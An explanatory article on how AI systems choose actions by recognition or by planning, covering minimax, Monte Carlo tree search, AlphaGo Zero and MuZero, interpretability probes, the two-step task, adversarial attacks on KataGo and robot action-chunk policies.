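# Recognition versus planning in artificial systems

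## What it means to recognise a situation and what it means to plan

An artificial system, whether it plays chess, steers a robot or writes text, can choose an action in two ways. It can recognise the situation as one of a familiar kind and give the response it has learned for that kind. Or it can plan, which means working out what several actions would lead to and choosing one by comparing the results. People do both. A driver brakes at a red light without weighing alternatives, but thinks through two or three detours when a bridge is closed.

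For decades, most programs could either recognise situations or plan, but not both. Chess programs and route finders searched through possibilities using rules that programmers had written, while neural networks, which learn from examples, labelled photographs and transcribed speech. Networks now play games, control robots and solve puzzles that seem to require foresight, and researchers disagree about how they do it. A network may have learned to plan, or it may have learned so many good responses that it doesn't need to.

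### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The definition does not specify how the rule works internally. A reactive policy chooses an action without predicting and comparing the consequences of alternatives.

Perceiving a situation is separate from deciding what to do in it. A camera system that outputs "pedestrian ahead" identifies the situation but doesn't choose a response. The decision to brake may come from a fixed rule or from a program that simulates the car's path under several steering angles, and the quality of the camera system doesn't show which. The dispute is about how networks decide, not whether they can perceive. Recognition can also produce the decision, as when a chess network outputs "the good move here" as a label for a board position.

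Planning needs more parts than recognition. One is a world model, which is whatever a system uses to predict what follows from an action. Programmers may supply it, as with the rules of chess, or the system may learn it. Another is a value, an estimate of how well things will go from a given state. A system plans when it forms possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and chooses an action by comparing them. Computers usually plan by search, a procedure that generates and evaluates many possible sequences of actions. Look-ahead is weaker than planning. A system looks ahead if it represents future moves or states and uses them in its present choice, even if it considers only one future without comparing it with any other.

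### A tree with two moves

Take an invented game for two players, with scores counted from the first player's side. The first player can choose move A or move B, and the opponent then has two possible replies. A value function gives these scores:

| First player's move | Score straight after it | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | +9 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +2 |

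A player who judges the positions straight after the first move picks A, since 3 beats 1. Minimax, the classic procedure for two-player games, goes one ply further (a ply is one move by one player). It assumes that the opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for the first player, gives each move the score of that reply, and takes the best of the results:

- A is worth min(−5, +9) = −5.
- B is worth min(0, +2) = 0.
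- The larger of the two is 0, so the choice is B.

Both calculations use the same value function, but minimax applies it one ply later, when the problem with A is visible. The result also depends on the world model, which here includes a prediction about the opponent. If the opponent chose between replies by tossing a coin, A would average +2 and B only +1, so A would be the better move.

Even the player who picked A planned one ply deep, because comparing the two positions requires knowing where each move leads. With a more accurate value function that scored the position after A at −5 immediately, that player would have chosen B without looking at any replies. A purely reactive policy would skip even the comparison, but it need not play worse, because with enough experience of similar positions it could produce B directly from the starting position. An observer who sees only the move B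 cannot tell which method produced it, and this causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

The number of lines of play a planner could search grows exponentially with depth. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 lines of four plies and 729 million of six. Practical programs use a policy to skip unpromising moves and a value function to evaluate positions before the end of the game, so planners also rely heavily on recognition.

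### Learning, and when the planning happens

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. A model-free learner keeps an estimate of how good each action is and, after each attempt, shifts that estimate towards the reward received. A model-based learner builds a model of what each action leads to, and uses it to compute the value of actions when it has to choose. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the trade-off between the two. Model-based control takes time and computation but adapts at once to a change in the world, because it uses the updated model for every choice the change affects. Model-free control is fast and needs little computation, but it wastes information.

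The label "model-free" can mislead when applied to large networks. It means only that nobody gave the network a world model or explicitly trained it to build one. It leaves open what the trained network computes, which matters in several of the cases below.

A system can also plan at different times. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates decision-time planning, in which an agent uses its model to choose what to do now, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself while it is not acting. A chess program that searches before each move plans at decision time. In amortised planning, a program might instead search millions of positions before the game, and its designers would train a network on the results. The network then chooses moves during the game without searching again.

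### Networks, tokens and ratings

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using its weights and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Training makes many small changes to the weights to improve the outputs.

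Most current language models are transformers, networks in which each part of the input can draw on information from other parts. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each run of the network, called a forward pass, has a fixed number of successive steps. Each pass computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program around the model picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer are called its chain of thought, and later forward passes can use them as working memory.

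Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that this difference matters for search. Each step of a search depends on what the previous one found, as does the decision to stop, and a hard problem may need ten steps or ten thousand. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers cannot add steps as needed, whereas a chain of thought can record a partial result and continue from it. The argument rules out unlimited search in one pass but still allows for a short plan. The invented game above has four final positions, and a network could in principle score all four in parallel and compare them within a few layers.

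Several of the chess results use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to an expected score. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent.

### What behaviour can show

If good moves do not prove planning, we need other evidence of it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that an agent without an explicit world model plans: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them in choosing its actions. They wrote these conditions for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but the conditions apply to any system and are close to definitions of planning in neuroscience and earlier AI research.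 Some studies of language models use stricter criteria.

The oldest behavioural test for telling planning from habit, outcome devaluation, comes from animal psychology. A planner should change its behaviour as soon as it learns that a goal has lost its value, while a system acting from habit should carry on until it learns from experience to stop. *Place vs. Response Learning* traces the test to experiments by Adams and Dickinson, among others, in the 1980s. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food unappealing, commonly by pairing it with an injection that causes illness. If the rat still presses when it later gets the lever back, the pressing counts as a habit. Experimenters give no food during the test, because a rat that tasted the devalued food after each press could learn to stop pressing without foresight.

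Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran a version with 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group trained for two days on the final reward schedule, the other for seven. Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes to drink its fill of the flavour it had worked for or, on another day, the other flavour, to control for fullness. It then had ten minutes with the lever but no rewards. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for, while the long-trained mice pressed about as much on both days. When the experimenters suppressed the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the long-trained mice again became sensitive to whether they had drunk their fill of the flavour they had worked for. The same lever press can therefore come from two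 different processes, and practice shifts a mouse from one to the other.

Experimenters can run the same test on a machine by changing a network's goal after training and looking at its first choices, before any new learning. But many networks receive the goal as part of their input, and a network that has trained on a thousand goals may have learned a response for each. Quick adjustment is therefore good evidence of planning only if the new goal lies well outside the training examples. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, that someone who has seen three questions of a type may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand can answer the next by something like muscle memory.

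Another sign of planning is that performance improves with extra thinking time. A planner can use the time to examine more possibilities, but a reactive policy has no use for it once it has produced its response. Researchers can provide this time by letting a search program run longer, letting a language model write more, or making a game-playing agent stand still for a few steps while its network keeps computing. Bush and colleagues regard such gains as only suggestive, since other mechanisms could produce them. For instance, a network that passes information from each square of a board only to the neighbouring squares needs several rounds before a wall on the far side can affect its output, so more rounds will help it even if it never compares two courses of action.

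### A habit that looks like a plan

The two-step task became popular with psychologists because it yields hundreds of informative choices instead of one. In the original version, a person chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but on 30 per cent of trials the action leads to the other state. Each state offers two further options, whose chances of paying out drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

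The informative trials are those where a reward follows a rare transition. Akam and colleagues also use a reduced task, in which 80 per cent of transitions are common and each state has a single option, so the arithmetic is short. Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5 and the learner moves an estimate halfway towards each new result. Suppose it then chooses A, lands in b through a rare transition, and gets a reward there (counted as 1).

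A simple model-free learner raises its estimate of the value of the action it took. If it took action A, its estimate for A might rise from 0.5 to 0.75 while its estimate for action B stays at 0.5, so it repeats A.

A model-based learner raises its estimate of the place where the reward appeared, so b goes to 0.75 and a stays at 0.5. It then works out what each action is worth, weighting each state by the chance of reaching it:

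- A is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55.
- B is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70.

Over many trials, an experimenter can measure how often a subject repeats its first choice. If reward makes repetition more likely after common transitions and less likely after rare ones, the usual interpretation is that the subject plans.

Akam and colleagues built an agent that shows this pattern without planning. Their "reward-as-cue" agent treats the end of the last trial as a signal and uses model-free learning to learn what to do after each of four signals. It chooses A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. In the example above, it switches to B, just as the planner does, but it has never predicted where B leads. Its choice is a habit based on a subtler description of the situation than the experimenter had in mind.

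This agent can be distinguished from a planner because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's estimates depend on many trials. A second agent in the same paper uses all its past rewards to estimate which of the two states is currently more rewarding, then applies a fixed rule to turn that estimate into an action. With the best settings, it earned about as much as the planner. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish this second agent from the planner by fitting both models to the choices, but they used simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, whereas people in the original experiments did about 200. They also grant that the estimate is a kind of world model, and prefer to speak of a spectrum between model-free and model-based.

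Another flaw in the original task is that planning brings almost no extra reward. In simulation, the simple model-free agent won a reward on 55.8 per cent of trials and the planner on 55.7. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reaches the same conclusion. In the reduced task the planner does better, with 64.9 per cent against 59.4 for the model-free agent, but the stronger regularities that create this gap also make the clever habits worth learning.

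One remedy is to sometimes change where the actions lead, so that the habit stops working. If action A starts leading mostly to b, "reward in b, so choose B" becomes a bad rule, while a planner only has to update its model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later two-step experiment built on such reversals.

This problem has already arisen with artificial networks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, one that carries activations over from one step to the next, on a version of the two-step task. The network's choices matched the planner's pattern. The paper warns that other interpretations are possible, citing Akam and colleagues. The warning is justified because the transition probabilities stayed the same in every episode and the network received the last reward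 as an input. A habit of using that reward as a cue would have worked under these conditions, so the network's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it was planning.

### What the inside of a network can show

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network and change any of them, which they can't do in a mouse's brain. The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from them. For example, to test whether a chess network represents the move it will make after its next one, a researcher records the network's activations in many positions and notes which move it later made. The researcher then trains the probe to predict that move from the activations in some of the positions and tests it on the rest.

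A successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted. A reactive policy in a predictable world has a predictable future, so a probe with enough capacity can predict a later move from the current position. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training the same probe on the raw input and measuring how much better it performs on the activations. A probe may also detect something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that relies instead on which word is present, since most words belong mainly to one category.

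A network may represent information that plays no part in its output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of them only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with roughly 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well on networks trained with other tenses included. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. In one design, starting with random representations instead cut the probe's accuracy from 78 to 63 per cent. Finding a future action in a network's activations with a probe therefore does not establish whether the network uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the output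 changes.

Activation patching is the most precise of the common interventions. In the invented game, a network might choose B, but choose A in a second version whose rules forbid the opponent's damaging reply to A. A researcher runs the network on both versions, copies the activations from one place in the second run into the same place in the first, and lets the first run finish. If the choice flips from B to A, it depends on something stored at that place that differs between the two versions, and the obvious candidate is the opponent's reply. The case is stronger if copying from other places has no effect.

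Ablation removes a component or sets its activations to zero. If the network then loses its skill, it depended on that component, but the experiment does not show what the component did. The network may also fail because the zeros are unusual input for its later layers, which is unrelated to how it normally works. The evidence is stronger if the damage is selective, for example if the network still plays ordinary positions well and fails only where the right move depends on a later one. If the network keeps its skill, the result is also ambiguous, because other components may hold a copy of the information.

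Steering adds a chosen direction, often one found by a probe, to the activations. If adding the direction for "the box goes left" makes an agent take a new route that moves the box left, the representation can control behaviour. A large enough change to the activations can disturb almost any output, so researchers compare its effect with the effects of equally large changes in other directions.

These interventions can show that a represented future affects the present choice, which is look-ahead. Planning also requires at least two courses of action, a prediction of where each leads, and a choice that changes when one of the predictions changes. In the invented game, showing that the network represents its intended move B and the reply to it would not be enough to establish planning. Better evidence would be that changing the predicted outcome of A, the move the network rejects, makes the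 network choose A instead.

### Four places where planning can happen

Where the planning takes place decides which of these tools apply, and it gives the nine cases their order.

Planning can take place in a search program built around the network. The game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero work this way, and so do robots that try out actions in a learned model before moving. The whole system clearly plans, since engineers wrote the search, so the main question is how much the network contributes.

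Planning can take place in the computation that produced the training data. A chess network trained on a search program's evaluations makes strong moves without searching. The question is how strong its moves remain in positions unlike those it was trained on.

Planning can also take place inside the network's activations, with no intermediate steps written out. This is called latent planning, and probes and patching are especially useful for studying it. The candidates are the chess network Leela, the Sokoban agent, language models that seem to choose a rhyme before they reach it, and language models that have to solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps.

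Finally, planning can take place in the text that a language model writes. Anyone can read such a plan and check it against a formal planning problem, but reading the text is not enough to determine whether the model's later action depends on the futures it described.

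## How AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero combine a network with a search

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Each player tries to surround territory and can remove a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. Programmers struggled with Go for decades because the number of possible games is enormous and, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful rules of thumb for it. Programs had to learn such rules from examples.

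In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network gave every move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts and then refined it by reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. The search used the policy network to pick out moves worth examining, then judged the resulting positions using the value network and quick simulated games played to the end.

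*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a simpler and much stronger successor to AlphaGo. It has a single network, trained without human games, and drops AlphaGo's quick simulated games. The network does the recognising, turning a board into move probabilities and a value in one forward pass. The rules of Go serve as the world model. Monte Carlo tree search uses the network and the rules to compare continuations, and the program plays the move the search favours, even when the network alone would have picked another.

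### One search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of positions, one simulation at a time. The current position is the root, and each move leads to a further position. A simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
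3. Evaluation: it runs the network once on the new position, which gives a probability for each possible next move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
4. Backup: it goes back along the path to the root, adds one visit to every move on the way, and includes the new value in each move's average. The value changes sign from one ply to the next, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

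The score used in the first step is

Score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is a position and a is a move from it. Q(s, a) is the average value returned by simulations through the move, or 0 if there have been none. P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move, usually called its prior. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search follows the network's suggestions at first and relies more and more on its own results.

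Suppose a player has three moves, attack, defend and connect, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let c be 1. No move has any visits at first, so all three scores are 0, and in this example the tie goes to the move with the highest prior. The values in the table are invented.

| Simulation | Score of attack | Score of defend | Score of connect | Move followed | Value of new position | New average for that move |
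|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | attack | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | attack | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | defend | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | defend | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | defend | +0.2 | +0.2 |

In the second simulation, attack scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.5, so the program follows it again. The position after attack is already in the tree, so this time the simulation continues to a reply by the opponent. The network gives the resulting position a value of −0.6, and the average for attack drops to −0.2. The next three simulations all follow defend. After these five simulations, defend has three visits, attack has two and connect has none. The program plays defend, the most visited move, although the network had given attack twice the probability.

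Minimax counts only the opponent's best reply to each move, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages over all the replies it has tried. As simulations accumulate, a growing share goes to the opponent's best replies, and the average moves towards the minimax value. With a limited number of simulations, the average can still be far from that value, particularly if the network gives the crucial reply a low prior.

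### How the search trains the network

The visit counts also serve as training data. In the example, the search gave 40 per cent of its visits to attack and 60 per cent to defend, whereas the network's initial probabilities were 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The search's proportions are usually a better guide because the search has applied the network to several later positions, so DeepMind trained the network to reproduce those proportions.

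AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For every position it stored the visit proportions π and the eventual result z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's value for the position, p(a) is its probability for move a, and the sum runs over all moves. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's proportions. In the example it starts at 0.93 and falls to its minimum of 0.67 if the network learns to answer 40, 60 and 0 per cent straight away.

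The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Its priors direct simulations towards better sequences of moves, and its value estimates for the positions at the ends of those sequences are more accurate, so the search produces better targets for the following round. Silver and colleagues let a new network generate games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the best one so far.

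Such a loop can miss good moves, because a move with a low prior gets few visits and therefore a low target. To counter this, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the root during self-play, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visit counts.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-trained network did, but the self-trained player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

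### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and entered it in a tournament with five seconds per move. They also entered the same network without search, playing the move it rated most probable. AlphaGo Master competed too. It used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

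| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |

Adding search raises the network's rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search, though nobody has played enough games to check this. Yet the network alone was rated within 90 points of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion, which ran a full search on 176 graphics processors.

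Much of the network's skill comes from planning done during training, because it learned by imitating the results of millions of searches. Its rating of 3,055 therefore doesn't show how strong recognition would be without any planning. The 2,130 points measure what a new search still adds after that training.

Ladders are an example of something that is hard to put into a network. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a few stones and the other keeps extending them, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. Beginners learn to follow it move by move, since each step has only one sensible reply. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders surprisingly late in its training. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an AlphaZero-type network on human games. This convolutional network, which builds up its view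 of the board from small neighbouring patches, recognised ladders with 59 per cent accuracy. A version with some transformer layers, which connect distant points directly, reached 80 per cent.

AlphaZero, also from 2017, applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play*, it used one architecture for all three games and was slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero, although it did not use the board's symmetries. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) includes games that it won against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, but AlphaZero could manage with far fewer because it evaluated them better.

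### MuZero learns the model it searches

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game, and most problems outside board games come without such a rulebook. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a model that the program learns for itself. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

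- The representation function h turns what the program has observed, such as recent boards or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state: s⁰ = h(observations).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

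The superscripts count imagined steps from the present. To search, MuZero applies h once to the current observation and then uses g wherever AlphaZero would have applied the rules. It receives a list of legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree it can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, and it has to learn from experience that neither is useful.

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs its model forward for five steps using the actions actually taken. Training pushes the predicted reward at each step toward the real reward, the move probabilities toward the search's visit proportions, and the value toward the later outcome. It does not require the model to predict the next screen.

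Earlier systems often tried to predict the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that planning in pixels takes too much computation in large problems, and that most of the effort goes into details that don't affect the decision. A field of flickering stars behind a spaceship, for example, may fill most of the image without affecting the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls MuZero's kind of model value-equivalent. Such a model can represent the world in any way, as long as planning in it yields the same rewards and values as planning in the real environment.

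With this learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, where the best earlier agents had used model-free training. At Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training. It did as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the true rules. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games, where the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. MuZero played these games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's policy.

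*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists several later extensions of MuZero: Stochastic MuZero for games of chance such as backgammon, Sampled MuZero for problems with very many possible actions, and EfficientZero, which also trains the model to predict its own next hidden state.

### Where MuZero's planning helps

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose actions while it gathers experience, and to choose actions when it is tested. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks: three video games (including Pac-Man), control of three simulated bodies, Sokoban, and Go on a 9 by 9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100 per cent.

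| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead for training targets, no other search | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and search during the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes during learning. An agent that trained with search and then acted without it kept about nine tenths of the full score. That figure is a median across tasks, though, and search during the test helped considerably more in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright, than in the others.

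A shallow search was usually enough. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the resulting policy was about as good as with a deeper search in most tasks, and still reasonable in Sokoban and Go. One plausible reason is that each round of training stores the results of a short search in the network, and the next search starts from those improved values, so information about later states can reach earlier ones a couple of steps at a time. Too many simulations sometimes made the policy worse.

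Hamrick and colleagues found that planning helped only modestly in new situations, although people often justify it by its flexibility there. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on unseen mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which the score fell sharply. Search helped more with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, especially for agents trained on few mazes. Even then, the scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes.

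A perfect simulator doesn't help much if the value function is wrong. Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without consulting the policy. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations try each action once, and the agent takes the action whose outcome has the highest estimated value. This agent did far worse than one that followed the policy and never searched. The likely cause is that the value function was inaccurate for outcomes of actions the policy rarely takes, because such outcomes seldom occurred in training.

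### Where MuZero's model is accurate

MuZero's learned model has a similar weakness. He, Moerland and colleagues (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The researchers gave the model sequences of actions, added up the predicted rewards, and compared the totals with the real ones.

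The predictions were nearly perfect a step or two ahead but got worse with every further step, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were also worse for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policy that the same agent learned later. These errors limit planning, because a search can't discover that a new policy is better if the model predicts its results wrongly.

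He and colleagues then tested whether the model could support a search on its own. They gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout, and worked only partly on the pole task. When they restored the learned priors, search improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than it did with the true dynamics. In Breakout, search never beat the policy alone.

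MuZero's priors save time, as AlphaZero's do, and also keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate. He et al. suspect that MuZero owes its success less to planning with the model than to the better policy and value estimates that come from training it. Experiments on three small tasks can't settle that, and MuZero's long searches at Go worked well. But those searches also used the priors, so they don't show that the model could evaluate a style of play unlike MuZero's own.

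In a side experiment, Hamrick and colleagues trained the model to predict whole observations. This made it slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

### A mistake that search often fails to correct

KataGo, a free Go program of the AlphaZero type, searches with the true rules rather than a learned model, but its evaluations of positions can still be wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such errors by training an adversary, an opponent meant solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

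The first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which found something more serious. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. With 600 simulations per move of its own, it had these results against KataGo:

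| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, since the last two rows are both well below 97.3 per cent, though with only 50 games each the difference between them may be chance. But it takes a great deal of computation to make KataGo less prone to a mistake that an amateur would avoid. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million simulations take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

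For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. The formula suggests why the search didn't correct the network sooner. A search averages the network's values over many later positions, which partly cancels out errors that go in different directions. Here the ring is present in almost all of those positions, and the network misjudges it in the same way each time, so thousands of simulations repeat one mistake. The search can correct it only by reaching positions close to the capture, and the priors direct few simulations there.

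Other Go programs share the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's game records. Using it without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games when KataGo had 4,096 simulations and 17.5 per cent when KataGo had 100,000.

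*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. A new adversary won 56 per cent of games against the resulting May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. The second defence alternated nine rounds of training KataGo against an adversary with nine rounds of training the adversary against KataGo. The last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at the same search budget. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from processing the board in small patches. That program lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary trained against it.

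How much search helps depends on the attack. Another adversary beat the version of KataGo from the nine-round defence in 81 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but in only 4 per cent when it ran 4,096. That adversary also captured rings, so KataGo was making broadly the same kind of mistake, but eight times as much search nearly eliminated it.

Ju and colleagues report that their mixture of convolutional and transformer layers cut the success rate of the original ring attack from 70 to 24 per cent on 24 recorded games. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy, so the harder test is an adversary that trains against the new network.

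Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely one. In self-play, KataGo plays only against an opponent that evaluates positions the same way it does. If neither side tries to capture a large ring, the training games contain few examples of such a capture, so training is unlikely to correct the network's evaluation.

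## Robots that react and robots that plan with a learned model

A Go program can search for a minute because the board stays as it is, and the rules determine the exact result of every move. But objects around a robot can slip and roll while its controller computes, many robot arms take 50 commands a second, and no set of rules determines exactly what happens when a gripper closes on a wet glass. A robot that plans therefore needs a learned world model, as MuZero does, and has to build it from camera images. Many robots avoid needing a world model by mapping images directly to movements.

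### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google's researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it produced positions and rotations for a gripper (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second.

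Most newer models for handling objects produce a block of movements in one go, called an action chunk. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes such a policy as

π(A(t) | o(t)), where A(t) = [a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1)]

Here o(t) is the robot's input at time t, made up of camera images, the instruction and readings from its joints. A(t) is a chunk of H actions, and the policy π assigns a probability to every possible chunk.

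A chunk lists future actions, as a plan does, but the design doesn't require the network to predict their results or compare one chunk with another. It can learn the whole chunk as a single response to the situation. The network might still compare alternatives in its activations, and success rates alone can't rule that out.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system from the company Physical Intelligence. The system has about 5 billion weights. Most belong to a vision-language model, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that turns the larger network's activations into movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a chunk of 50 actions, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

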